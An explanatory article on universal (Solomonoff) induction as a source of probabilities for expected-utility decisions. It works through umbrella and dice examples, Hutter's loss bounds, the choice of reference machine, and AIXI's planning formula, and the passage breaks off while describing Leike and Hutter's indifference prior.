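# Universal induction as a basis for expected-utility decisions

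## What are universal induction and expected utility, and how do they fit together?

Universal induction, often called Solomonoff induction, is a method for predicting what comes next in a stream of data. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory (the study of how short a program can be and still describe a given object), published the idea in 1964.

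Expected-utility theory is an account of how a rational person chooses between options when she doesn't know how they will turn out. For each option, she scores every possible outcome, multiplies each score by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. The theory has no method for finding these probabilities, and universal induction is a candidate for providing them.

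### Utility, loss and the umbrella

The score of an outcome is its utility: a number for how good the outcome is, or how strongly the chooser prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o)

where Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes o", P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o if she does A, and U(o) is its utility.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to calculate expected utility, because the sum depends on the distances between their utilities. The usual way to measure those distances goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, and she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance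 of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all her utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive number, would not change any of her decisions.

Because of that freedom it makes no difference whether one maximises utility or minimises loss, which is utility turned upside down. Marcus Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, works with losses. He assumes that they have an upper and a lower limit and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. His illustration is a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses:

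| Loss | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

Even the right choice on a rainy day has a loss of 0.3, because rain is less pleasant than sunshine. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so the problem splits into forecasting the weather and then choosing whether to carry one.

Let p be the chance of rain. The expected loss of the umbrella is 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.2p. The expected loss of the sunglasses is p. The umbrella is better when 0.1 + 0.2p is less than p, that is, when p is greater than 1/8.

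So a walker with these losses should carry the umbrella on many days when rain is unlikely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a more extreme example. A test indicates that a patient has a 10% chance of cancer. The loss is 1 for missing a cancer and 0.01 for treating or testing a healthy patient. Acting as if the patient has cancer has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The paper mistakenly gives the second figure as 0.01, but even then acting has the lower expected loss.

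The threshold also depends on how far apart the losses are. If the loss for having an umbrella in sunshine rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the threshold rises from 1/8 to 2/9.

### Where the chance of rain comes from

The walker has a rule but cannot apply it yet, because she has no value for p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several things p could be: her own degree of belief, an objective chance, or the degree of belief that her evidence warrants. The formula works equally well with any of them.

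Most Bayesians take p to be a degree of belief, and they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another and be updated correctly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes this as the establishment view. A person starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities she gives to the hypotheses before seeing any data. Rationality requires her to update the prior by the rules of probability as data come in, but it doesn't tell her which prior to start with. Two walkers with the same losses but different priors could therefore see the same week of weather and disagree about the umbrella without either being irrational.

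A forecast alone also doesn't determine what to do, because the choice depends on the losses attached to each outcome. If the chance of rain is 10%, the losses in Hutter's table favor taking sunglasses, but a courier carrying paper manuscripts would have different losses and would take the umbrella. Decision theory solves the problem of acting well when the probabilities are known, and Solomonoff's theory deals with prediction when they are unknown. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) builds his theory of ideal agents by using Solomonoff's theory to supply the probabilities that decision theory needs.

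### The universal mixture

A hypothesis here is anything that assigns a probability to every finite string of observations, such as "rain, dry, dry". We write ν for a hypothesis, ν(x) for the probability it gives to the string x, and μ for the true, unknown distribution that generates the data. After seeing x, a Bayesian multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by ν(x), then divides by the total so that the new weights, called posterior weights, add up to one. This shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave x a high probability.

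She predicts by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, each in proportion to its current weight, so she doesn't need to decide which hypothesis is true. This average is the Bayes mixture, ξ. Before she can use it, she has to choose the hypotheses and their starting weights.

Solomonoff's answer to both questions relies on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936. It has a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape, and, as far as anyone knows, it can carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other when given a suitable program. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on one chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Rathmanner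 and Hutter compare a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, while a program for the random digits has to contain them all.

A hypothesis has a complexity as well, namely the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. The universal prior gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no program is the beginning of a longer one, and this keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. The universal mixture is

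ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

with the sum running over all the hypotheses in the class. The predicted probability that the symbol a comes next, after the string x, is ξ(xa) / ξ(x).

This formula combines two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and the formula gives every computable hypothesis a prior weight above zero. Ockham's razor favours simple theories, and the formula gives more prior weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Because no term in the sum is negative, ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) for every hypothesis ν in the class. This property, called dominance, means that the mixture always gives the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one hypothesis gives them. The proofs that decisions based on ξ are nearly as good as decisions based on μ start from this inequality.

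A second construction gives much the same distribution. Solomonoff's distribution M assigns x the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when coin flips choose each bit of its program. A particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n), so M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over the shortest-form programs whose output begins with x. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) restates the standard result that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor in sequence prediction. M favours simplicity even though no such preference was built in, because coin flips are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one.

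Solomonoff's 1964 paper had the main ideas but, as Sterkenburg recounts, was not fully rigorous. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the missing rigour in 1970 and 1971. He widened the class to include hypotheses that a program can only approximate from below, some of which have probabilities that add up to less than one. The wider class has the advantage of containing its own mixture, although nobody can compute that mixture exactly. Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin had meanwhile arrived at the complexity measure independently of Solomonoff. In the early 2000s, Hutter extended the work to decisions. He gave limits on the extra loss that a user of ξ can suffer and introduced AIXI, an ideal agent for settings where actions change what happens next.

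### Two rainy days

Suppose the walker has moved to a new town and considers only two hypotheses about its weather. Under the dry hypothesis, it rains each day with probability 0.05, whatever happened the day before. Under the wet hypothesis, the probability is 0.5. Suppose also that the shortest program for the dry hypothesis is 3 bits long and the shortest program for the wet hypothesis is 10 bits long. These lengths are invented, and a real machine might well need fewer bits for 0.5 than for 0.05, but only the seven-bit difference affects the result.

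The starting weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−10) = 1/1024, so the odds are 128 to 1 in favour of the dry hypothesis. A rainy day is ten times as probable under the wet hypothesis, so each rainy day divides the odds by ten. They fall to 12.8 to 1 after the first and 1.28 to 1 after the second. The forecast is the weighted average of 0.05 and 0.5, using the hypotheses' current weights. Combining it with Hutter's table gives the expected losses.

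| Data so far | Weight of dry hypothesis | Weight of wet hypothesis | Predicted chance of rain | Expected loss, umbrella | Expected loss, sunglasses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.053 | Sunglasses |
| One rainy day | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.083 | Sunglasses |
| Two rainy days | 0.561 | 0.439 | 0.247 | 0.149 | 0.247 | Umbrella |

The first rainy day raises the forecast from about 0.05 to about 0.08, which is still below 1/8, so the walker keeps wearing sunglasses. The second raises it to about 0.25, which changes the decision.

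At that moment the dry hypothesis is still the more probable of the two, at 56%. If the walker had picked the more probable hypothesis and acted as if it were true, she would have used a forecast of 0.05 and gone out in sunglasses. Taking the umbrella has higher expected utility because the average includes even a hypothesis that is probably false, and getting soaked would greatly reduce her utility.

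The prior also affects the choice. With equal starting weights, the first forecast would have been 0.275, and the agent would have taken the umbrella on the first morning. It chose sunglasses on both mornings because the dry hypothesis started with a seven-bit advantage. New evidence can change the decision back. After the two wet days, three dry days in a row lower the forecast to about 0.10, and the agent returns to sunglasses.

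The full method works the same way, with infinitely many hypotheses instead of two. At each step, the user computes the probability of every possible next observation using ξ and takes the action with the smallest expected loss.

### Four principles

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, try to show that anyone who accepts a few demands on behaviour must combine universal induction with expected utility. In their setting, an agent watches a sequence of bits and must guess which program is producing them. The reward depends on both the program it guesses and the program that is actually producing the bits.

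Sunehag and Hutter's first principle, computability, is part of the task, since a guess about the future must be a program. The second, rationality, concerns which bets the agent accepts. If it accepts a bet, it must accept any positive multiple of that bet, and if it accepts two bets separately, it must accept them together. It must be willing to take a bet that cannot lose, and it may not turn down one that is certain to win. They prove from conditions of this kind that the agent behaves as if it had assigned a probability to each program and were maximising expected reward. They therefore derive expected utility, which the earlier account assumed.

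The third principle, indifference, fixes the starting probabilities. Before any data arrive, the choice between programs may depend only on their lengths and on the rewards. Treating each successive bit of a program as equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n). Adding up the weights of all the programs that produce a given string yields M. The fourth principle is time consistency. If the rewards stay the same, an observation that agrees with the agent's chosen program should not make the agent switch to another. The surviving programs therefore keep their relative weights, which is ordinary Bayesian updating.

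Sunehag and Hutter argue that all four principles are necessary. Without rationality, the agent could keep naming the same short program forever. Without indifference, it could start from any beliefs, and without time consistency, it could switch to different initial beliefs partway through.

The argument for expected utility is firmer than the one for universal induction, but its proof assumes that the rewards at stake shrink towards zero along the list of possible programs. If the rewards are only bounded, then unless the agent accepts a further axiom, the same axioms yield a weaker kind of probability that may not add up properly over infinitely many cases.

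The argument for the universal prior relies on indifference, which depends on how one describes the possibilities. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a closed box holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of 1/2, while a code with one symbol for each item gives it 1/3. They resolve this ambiguity by taking the code from the reference machine, but the four principles do not determine which machine to use. Rathmanner and Hutter nonetheless call the universal prior "completely objective". Sterkenburg disagrees and counts the subjective choice of machine among the main challenges to Solomonoff's theory.

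## How good are decisions based on universal induction?

Whichever reference machine supplies the weights, one can judge ξ by comparing its user with an informed decision-maker, who knows the true distribution μ and always takes the action with the smallest expected loss under it. Nobody can have a lower expected loss than the informed decision-maker, but Hutter proved that over many decisions the user of ξ loses only slightly more. His theorems apply where choices do not affect what happens next, as in the umbrella example. Agents whose actions change what they later observe need separate treatment.

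### Counting mistakes

The simplest case is deterministic. Suppose a program of K bits prints the data, and at each step the user of ξ guesses whichever bit ξ makes more probable. A wrong guess means that ξ gave the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so each mistake at least halves the probability that ξ assigns to the whole string so far. Dominance keeps that probability at or above 2^(−K), because the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−K) and gives the string a probability of 1. The user therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the data continue. If the program is 20 bits long, the limit is 20 mistakes.

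No method can improve on this in general. Hutter considers a class that contains every string of n bits. Whatever a predictor guesses, some string in the class has the opposite bit at every step, so the predictor makes n mistakes on it. With equal weights on the 2^n strings, ξ also makes at most n mistakes.

The result limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. A short program can print a million zeros and then switch to ones, and the user of ξ may well make her first mistake at the switch.

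### Why the forecasts converge

When chance is involved, a good forecast can still turn out wrong, so the thing to compare is the two sets of probabilities. Hutter measures the gap between them by the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d_t = Σ μ(a | x) · ln( μ(a | x) / ξ(a | x) )

x is the data before step t, the sum runs over the possible next symbols a, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two forecasts agree and positive when they differ. D_n, or D for short, is the total of these divergences over the first n steps, averaged over the data that μ might generate.

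To show that this total stays finite, start from the fact that the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so adding up the divergences at each step amounts to comparing the probabilities of whole strings:

D_n = E[ ln( μ(x₁…x_n) / ξ(x₁…x_n) ) ]

where E stands for the expected value. By dominance, the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 1/w, where w is the prior weight of μ. This means that

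D_n ≤ ln(1/w)

The universal prior sets w = 2^(−K(μ)), and the right-hand side becomes K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of complexity.

This limit does not depend on n, the length of the data, so it holds however much data there is. If μ has a complexity of 20 bits, the total expected divergence never exceeds 13.9. The sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts, taken over the possible symbols, is at most d_t, so its expected total has the same limit. Infinitely many non-negative terms can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so the forecasts of ξ converge to those of μ with probability 1. Solomonoff proved this for binary data in 1978, and Hutter extended it to any finite alphabet.

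The same limit restricts how often ξ can be badly wrong. The expected number of steps at which its probability for a given symbol differs from the true one by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For a 20-bit μ and an error of more than 0.1, this is about 1,390 steps. Using a related measure of the gap between predicted and true probabilities, Hutter (2007) shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the chance of the total gap exceeding ln(1/w) by more than c is at most e^(−c/2). When c is 10, this chance is below 1%.

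In the walker's new town, the simple hypothesis (dry) started with a weight of 128/129 and the complex one (wet) with 1/129. Her total expected divergence is at most 0.008 if the town is dry and at most ln 129, or about 4.9, if it is wet. The prior therefore adds very little divergence unless the complex hypothesis is true.

### From forecasts to losses

Two forecasts can be very close and still lead to different actions. The walker switches to the umbrella when the chance of rain passes 1/8. If μ gives rain a probability of 0.126 and ξ gives it 0.124, the informed walker takes an umbrella and the user of ξ takes sunglasses. But this mistake adds only 0.0008 to her expected loss, which under μ is 0.126 with sunglasses and 0.1252 with the umbrella.

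Hutter generalizes this argument in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. The action chosen using ξ is at least as good under ξ as the informed action. If it is worse under μ, the whole disadvantage must come from the difference between the two forecasts. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, the disadvantage is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the forecasts, which is at most √(2d_t). The extra expected loss at each step therefore shrinks to zero along with d_t.

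Adding up the steps gives a limit of √(2nD) on the total extra loss, which Merhav and Feder had already found in 1998. Hutter's own bound needs a longer proof:

extra loss ≤ D + √(4LD + D²)

The extra loss is how much more the user of ξ is expected to lose in total over n steps than the informed decision-maker, whose expected total loss is L. D is at most K(μ) ln 2. Over long runs, the bound on the extra loss is tighter than Merhav and Feder's if the informed decision-maker loses less than 1/2 per step on average.

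L can keep growing, but it cannot exceed n because each loss is at most 1, and D stays below its fixed limit. The extra loss therefore grows no faster than the square root of n, so its average per step goes to zero. The table applies the formula to a μ of 20 bits when the informed decision-maker loses 0.2 per step, as she would by carrying an umbrella every day in the wet town.

| Steps | Informed loss L | Largest possible extra loss | Extra loss per step |
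|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 347 | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 3,344 | 0.0033 |

The bound is nearly uninformative for the first hundred decisions, since an average extra loss of 0.5 is half the scale. It becomes informative only after thousands of decisions. In the long run, if the informed decision-maker's total loss is finite, the ξ user's total loss is also finite. If the informed decision-maker's total loss grows without limit, the ratio of the two totals approaches 1.

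In many problems, the extra loss is smaller than the formula suggests. In the wet town the true chance of rain is 0.5, far above the threshold of 1/8. On any day when the walker wrongly wears sunglasses, her forecast is at least 0.375 too low, which adds at least 0.28 to the total squared error. The expected total is at most 4.9, so she can expect at most about 17 such days, however long she lives there. Each adds 0.3 to her loss, so her expected extra loss over a lifetime is at most about 5.2. Hutter notes that the extra loss stays finite whenever the true probabilities keep a fixed distance from the values at which the best action changes.

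### A dice game

Hutter uses a gambling example to calculate how long a player using ξ must wait to make a profit. A dealer has two dice, one with two black faces and four white, the other with four black and two white. In each round the dealer chooses which die to throw by a fixed rule unknown to the player, such as throwing the first die whenever the corresponding digit of π is 7. The player stakes $3 on a colour and receives $5 if it comes up.

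A player who knows the rule bets on the more likely colour and is right two times in three, so she makes an average of 2/3 × 5 − 3 = 1/3 of a dollar per round. Someone guessing at random loses an average of 50 cents per round.

To apply the loss bound, count a wrong guess as a loss of 1 and a right guess as 0. Over n rounds the informed player's expected loss is n/3. Breaking even requires three right guesses in five, which is a loss of 2n/5. The user of ξ can therefore afford an extra loss of 2n/5 − n/3 = n/15, and her expected profit is certain to be positive once

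D + √(4nD/3 + D²) < n/15

If we move D to the right, square both sides and cancel D², we get n > 330D. Since D is at most K ln 2, she needs no more than 330 ln 2 × K rounds, or about 229 rounds per bit of the game's description. If K is 20 bits, that is about 4,575 rounds.

Hutter also gives a simpler and looser formula, in which the number of rounds is (2 × range of profits / informed profit)² × K ln 2. The profits here range from −$3 to $2, a span of $5, so the first factor is (10 ÷ 1/3)² = 900. With K = 20 bits, the formula gives about 12,477 rounds.

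By round 4,575 the informed player has an expected profit of $1,525, while the user of ξ may only just have broken even. The same inequality allows her to be down $419, on average, at around round 1,030. These are upper limits and the real figures could be much lower, but they matter to someone who starts with $100, because the theorem assumes she can keep betting.

The wait is long because the informed player's edge is small compared with the noise. The edge is a fifteenth of the range of profits, and detecting a signal that faint takes roughly 15² = 225 repetitions. Hutter suggests that the player must learn K bits, each of which takes about that many repetitions. He concedes that he has no argument for treating the average profit as the signal, but the estimate grows in the same way as his formula. A larger edge shortens the wait considerably. If a correct guess returned $6 instead of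 $5, the limit would fall from 330D to 60D, or about 832 rounds.

### Could another method do better?

Hutter's lower bound uses a series of coins. Suppose each of 100 bits comes from its own biased coin, which lands on its favoured side 60% of the time. Someone who knows the favoured side of each coin expects to make 40 mistakes. For anyone else, the earlier bits contain no information about the next coin, so every predictor averages 50 mistakes across all possible patterns of bias. Each predictor therefore makes, on average, at least 10 more mistakes than the informed person on at least one pattern.

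The mixture ξ, with equal weights on all the patterns, can make as many as 60 mistakes, 20 more than the informed person. Hutter's bound for error counts, which uses the total squared error instead of D, is also exactly 20. So on problems like this one, no method can cut the worst case by more than half. Improving on the bound further requires extra assumptions about the losses or the class of hypotheses. For example, when the loss is the squared error of the forecast, the total extra loss never exceeds ln(1/w).

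Hutter also proves that ξ is Pareto-optimal, which means that no rival does at least as well under every hypothesis in the class and better under at least one. If such a rival existed, its average loss over the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, would be lower than the average loss of someone who uses ξ, because every weight is positive. But this average is the expected loss under ξ, and the user of ξ chooses her actions to minimize it, so no such rival can exist.

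Pareto optimality is a weak recommendation, because the proof works for any positive weights. A prior that gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^(−1000) and nearly everything else to the hypothesis that it will never rain again is also Pareto-optimal. Its forecasts converge too, but in the dice game a weight that small would raise the limit on the waiting time to about 229,000 rounds. Hutter treats Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement.

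All the bounds improve as the weight of the true hypothesis rises, but the weights cannot add up to more than 1, so raising some means lowering others. Hutter argues that 2^(−K) is the best compromise. Any rival set of weights v that a short program can approximate from below provides a code in which each hypothesis ν has a description of about log₂(1/v(ν)) bits. The shortest program for ν cannot be much longer than that description plus the program for v. Replacing v by 2^(−K) therefore raises the limit on D by at most a constant, whichever hypothesis is true.

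The constant is not always negligible. If the program for v has 50 bits, the constant can add 35 to the limit on D, which corresponds to more than 11,000 rounds in the dice game. The argument is also somewhat circular, as Hutter acknowledges by calling it "more of a bootstrap argument". He considers only weights with short programs, so he assumes the preference for simplicity that the argument is meant to support.

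Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity contributes anything. He argues that the predictions are reliable because of dominance, and that one can describe the same universal predictors without mentioning short programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) supports his view by proving that some predictors dominate the whole class, and have the same optimality properties, without being universal mixtures. Sterkenburg is right about eventual convergence, since any positive weights are enough for it. But the speed of convergence depends on the weight assigned to the true hypothesis. Hutter's argument gives a reason to prefer 2^(−K) for that weight, though only to someone who already limits the comparison to simple priors.

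### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is that μ belongs to the class. For the universal class, this means that some program can calculate the true probabilities, or at least approximate them from below. Hutter considers this a very weak assumption because, he argues, all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate.

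The losses must also have known limits, though *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2001) allows the losses to change from one step to the next or depend on the history. The bound grows with the range of the losses and is infinite if they have no limit. If the worst outcome has a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the bound for a 20-bit μ allows an extra loss of about 27,700, even when the informed decision-maker loses nothing.

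Finally, the results concern totals over many decisions, averaged over the data that μ would generate. They do not cover regret on arbitrary sequences. For a single decision, the only bound is √(2d_t), which the user cannot calculate without knowing μ. She knows that she will make a limited number of serious errors, but she cannot tell whether today's forecast is one of them. This matters a great deal if today's choice is the only important one.

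### When the truth is only near the class

The bounds weaken gradually if μ is outside the class but close to a hypothesis inside it. Hutter shows that if the total divergence between μ and this hypothesis never exceeds c, then D is at most ln(1/w) + c, where w is the hypothesis's weight. The rest of the argument is unchanged.

That condition is strict, because c has to cover all the steps together. If the neighbour is off by δ at every step, the total grows in proportion to n and the average extra loss may not vanish, though it stays small if δ is small. With δ = 0.001 and an informed loss of 0.2 per step, Hutter's formula gives a long-run average extra loss of at most about 0.03.

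Sometimes a series of closer and closer neighbours solves the problem. Suppose a coin's bias is a number that no program can compute. After n tosses the data can determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, and the class contains all fractions with ½ log₂ n binary digits, which are that precise. By Hutter's estimate, D then grows like ½ ln n, reaching only about 7 after a million tosses, so the average extra loss still goes to zero.

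When the source is further from the class, there may be no such help. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases* (Ryabko, 2010) separates two problems: predicting well when the source is in the class, and predicting any source as well as the best member of the class does. The second can be solved for processes with finite memory but not for all stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. Bayesian mixtures can fail even when a solution exists. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a class for which one predictor does as well in the long run, on every source, as the best member of the class, but every Bayesian mixture over that class falls short by a fixed amount per step on some source.

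That example needs a class too large to list. Solomonoff's class is countable, so dominance rules out this kind of failure when predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. This guarantee does not automatically extend to the umbrella and dice examples, because Hutter's loss bound depends on ξ being close to μ. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) recommends making the class large enough to contain the source, even if the average loss then never reaches zero. Universal induction applies this advice about as far as computability allows.

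Even when μ is in the class, the decision-maker may have only an approximation to ξ. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study this case with neural networks in mind. Let η be the total divergence, in bits, between ξ and the approximation. On average over environments drawn from the prior, the approximation adds at most η ln 2 to the total squared error, which is less than 0.01 when η is 0.01. In a single environment of weight w, however, the added error can be of the order of η/w. When w is 2^(−20) and η is 0.01, their upper bound on the total squared error is about 11,500, compared with 13.9 for ξ itself.

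The large errors come from histories that have very low probability under ξ. An approximation can replace the forecasts after such a history with coin flips, with little effect on its average performance, because the history hardly ever occurs under ξ. But in an environment where that history is certain to occur, the user gets all the bad forecasts. Li and Teng prove that for any positive η, there are infinitely many environments in which the damage is of this order.

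## Does the choice of programming language change the decision?

Every program length so far depended on the reference machine, or programming language. Suppose the walker measures her two hypotheses in a second language, where the wet hypothesis takes 3 bits and the dry one takes 10. Her losses and the weather are the same, but the odds now start at 128 to 1 in favour of the wet hypothesis. Her first forecast is 0.497 instead of 0.053, and she takes the umbrella on the first morning.

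She switches to sunglasses only after eleven dry days in a row. A dry day has a probability of 0.95 under the dry hypothesis and 0.5 under the wet one, so each dry day divides the odds on the wet hypothesis by 1.9. Sunglasses become the better choice when those odds fall below 1 to 5, because the forecast probability of rain is then below 1/8.

| Dry days so far | Forecast, first language | Choice | Forecast, second language | Choice |
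|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | Sunglasses | 0.497 | Umbrella |
| 5 | 0.050 | Sunglasses | 0.427 | Umbrella |
| 10 | 0.050 | Sunglasses | 0.128 | Umbrella |
| 11 | 0.050 | Sunglasses | 0.095 | Sunglasses |
| 20 | 0.050 | Sunglasses | 0.050 | Sunglasses |

The choice of language therefore changed eleven decisions. If the town is dry, carrying an umbrella adds 0.06 to her expected loss on each of those mornings, or 0.66 in total.

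### How far two languages can disagree

The usual defence of universal induction on this point is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program for V that runs programs written for U. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest U-program for x gives a V-program for x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. Changing the machine therefore changes the weight of each hypothesis, and the probability that the mixture gives to any string, by a factor of at most 2^c.

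The constant is the same for every x, but it depends on the two machines, and no single limit covers all pairs. The walker's swap changes each length by only seven bits, so a constant of 7 allows it. Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. For two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as a sequence grows. But if we fix the sequence first, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like, and whose probabilities for it differ by any ratio.

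Two universal machines can assign very different probabilities to the same string. Take a string s of a thousand random bits, which needs a program of about a thousand bits on a universal machine U. Let V be a machine that prints s if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program as U would. V is also universal, because any program for U runs on V with a 1 added to the front. But a program chosen by coin flips prints s with probability at least 1/2 on V, compared with about 2^(−1000) on U.

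Changing the universal machine can weaken the loss bounds for pure prediction, because an interpreter of c bits can add c ln 2 to the limit on D. In the dice game, each bit can add about 229 rounds to the longest possible wait for a profit, so a 100-bit interpreter can add about 22,900. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions a more extreme case, a universal machine with no programs of m bits or fewer. On that machine, the limit on the number of mistakes is greater than m, so it doesn't rule out a mistake at every one of the first m steps.

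### Why the difference fades under observation

Suppose one walker uses the first language and another in the same town uses the second. On the first morning their odds differ by a factor of 128 × 128 = 16,384. This factor stays constant, because the same weather multiplies both walkers' odds by the same amount. Their forecasts still converge, because the evidence moves both sets of odds far in the same direction. After 40 days with two days of rain, the odds in favour of the dry hypothesis are about 50 billion to 1 in the first language and 3 million to 1 in the second. Both walkers then forecast the same chance of rain to six decimal places, 0.050000.

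The convergence theorem applies to both mixtures, so when μ generates the data, their forecasts approach those of μ and therefore each other. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal mixtures of Solomonoff's kind, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

The argument also depends on the walker getting the evidence whatever she does. She learns about the weather by evening whether she took an umbrella or sunglasses that morning, but many other choices affect what evidence the chooser gets.

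### AIXI

Hutter designed AIXI for choices of this kind. At each step t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now an environment ν, which gives the probability of a series of percepts when the agent takes a given series of actions. The universal mixture has the same form as before:

ξ(e₁…e_t ∥ a₁…a_t) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…e_t ∥ a₁…a_t)

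The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the agent chooses. As before, w_ν can be 2^(−K(ν)). If the agent lives for m steps, AIXI's next action is the a_t that maximises

Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ∥ a₁…a_m)

which is the planning formula of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with the mixture as the environment.

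The equation is easiest to read from the right. For each complete future, AIXI adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by that future's probability under the mixture ξ. It then works backwards from step m to the present, summing over the possible percepts at each step and assuming that it will take the best action. This is expected utility with the total reward as the utility. AIXI needs no separate learning step, because ξ already includes the past percepts, and an environment that gave them a low probability contributes little to the sum. If the agent has no fixed lifetime, a discount makes later rewards count for less.

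If the true environment μ were known, using it in the formula in place of ξ would give the best possible agent for that environment. The agent that uses ξ is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

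### Why the prior can last forever

Suppose the walker will eat out on each of her 100 remaining evenings in the town. The canteen gives her a reward of 0.6 every time. She has never tried the bistro across the road. Under one hypothesis its cook is good and every meal there is worth 1, and under the other the cook is bad and every meal is worth 0. A single visit would show her which is true, and she could go to the better place from then on.

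Let q be the weight of the good-cook hypothesis. If she tries the bistro on the first evening, her expected total is 100q + (1 − q) × 0.6 × 99. If she always eats in the canteen, her total is 60. With a 10-bit program for the good cook and a 3-bit program for the bad one, q is 1/129 and trying the bistro gives her an expected total of 59.7, so she goes to the canteen. With the lengths swapped, that expected total rises to 99.7 and she goes to the bistro.

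This is like the umbrella example until the second evening. Her meal in the canteen was worth 0.6, as both hypotheses predicted, so q is still 1/129. She also has one fewer evening to use anything she might learn, so the bistro is slightly less attractive than before. She therefore eats in the canteen on all 100 evenings and gets a total value of 60, even if the cook is good and she could have had 100.

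Her forecasts are perfect, which is typical of AIXI. Leike and Hutter restate the theorem that, while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and its value is the expected future reward, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't extend to actions that AIXI never takes.

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI balances exploring against collecting rewards automatically, because its formula counts the higher rewards that useful information leads to later. This is correct, and the walker does the same calculation, so she would have tried the bistro if she had 200 evenings left. But how much AIXI explores depends on the prior, and under some universal priors it doesn't explore at all.

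### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter construct two such priors. The first, the indifference prior, makes every policy equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Suppose each action is a single bit. Starting from an ordinary universal machine U, they define a machine that reads the first m bits of its program as a key. The machine flips the agent's action wherever the key has a 1, then runs the rest of the program on U with the altered actions. The key's bits are fair coin flips, so the altered actions are too, whatever the agent does. The probabilities of the percepts then don't depend on the actions, so every policy has the same expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

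This machine is very artificial. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

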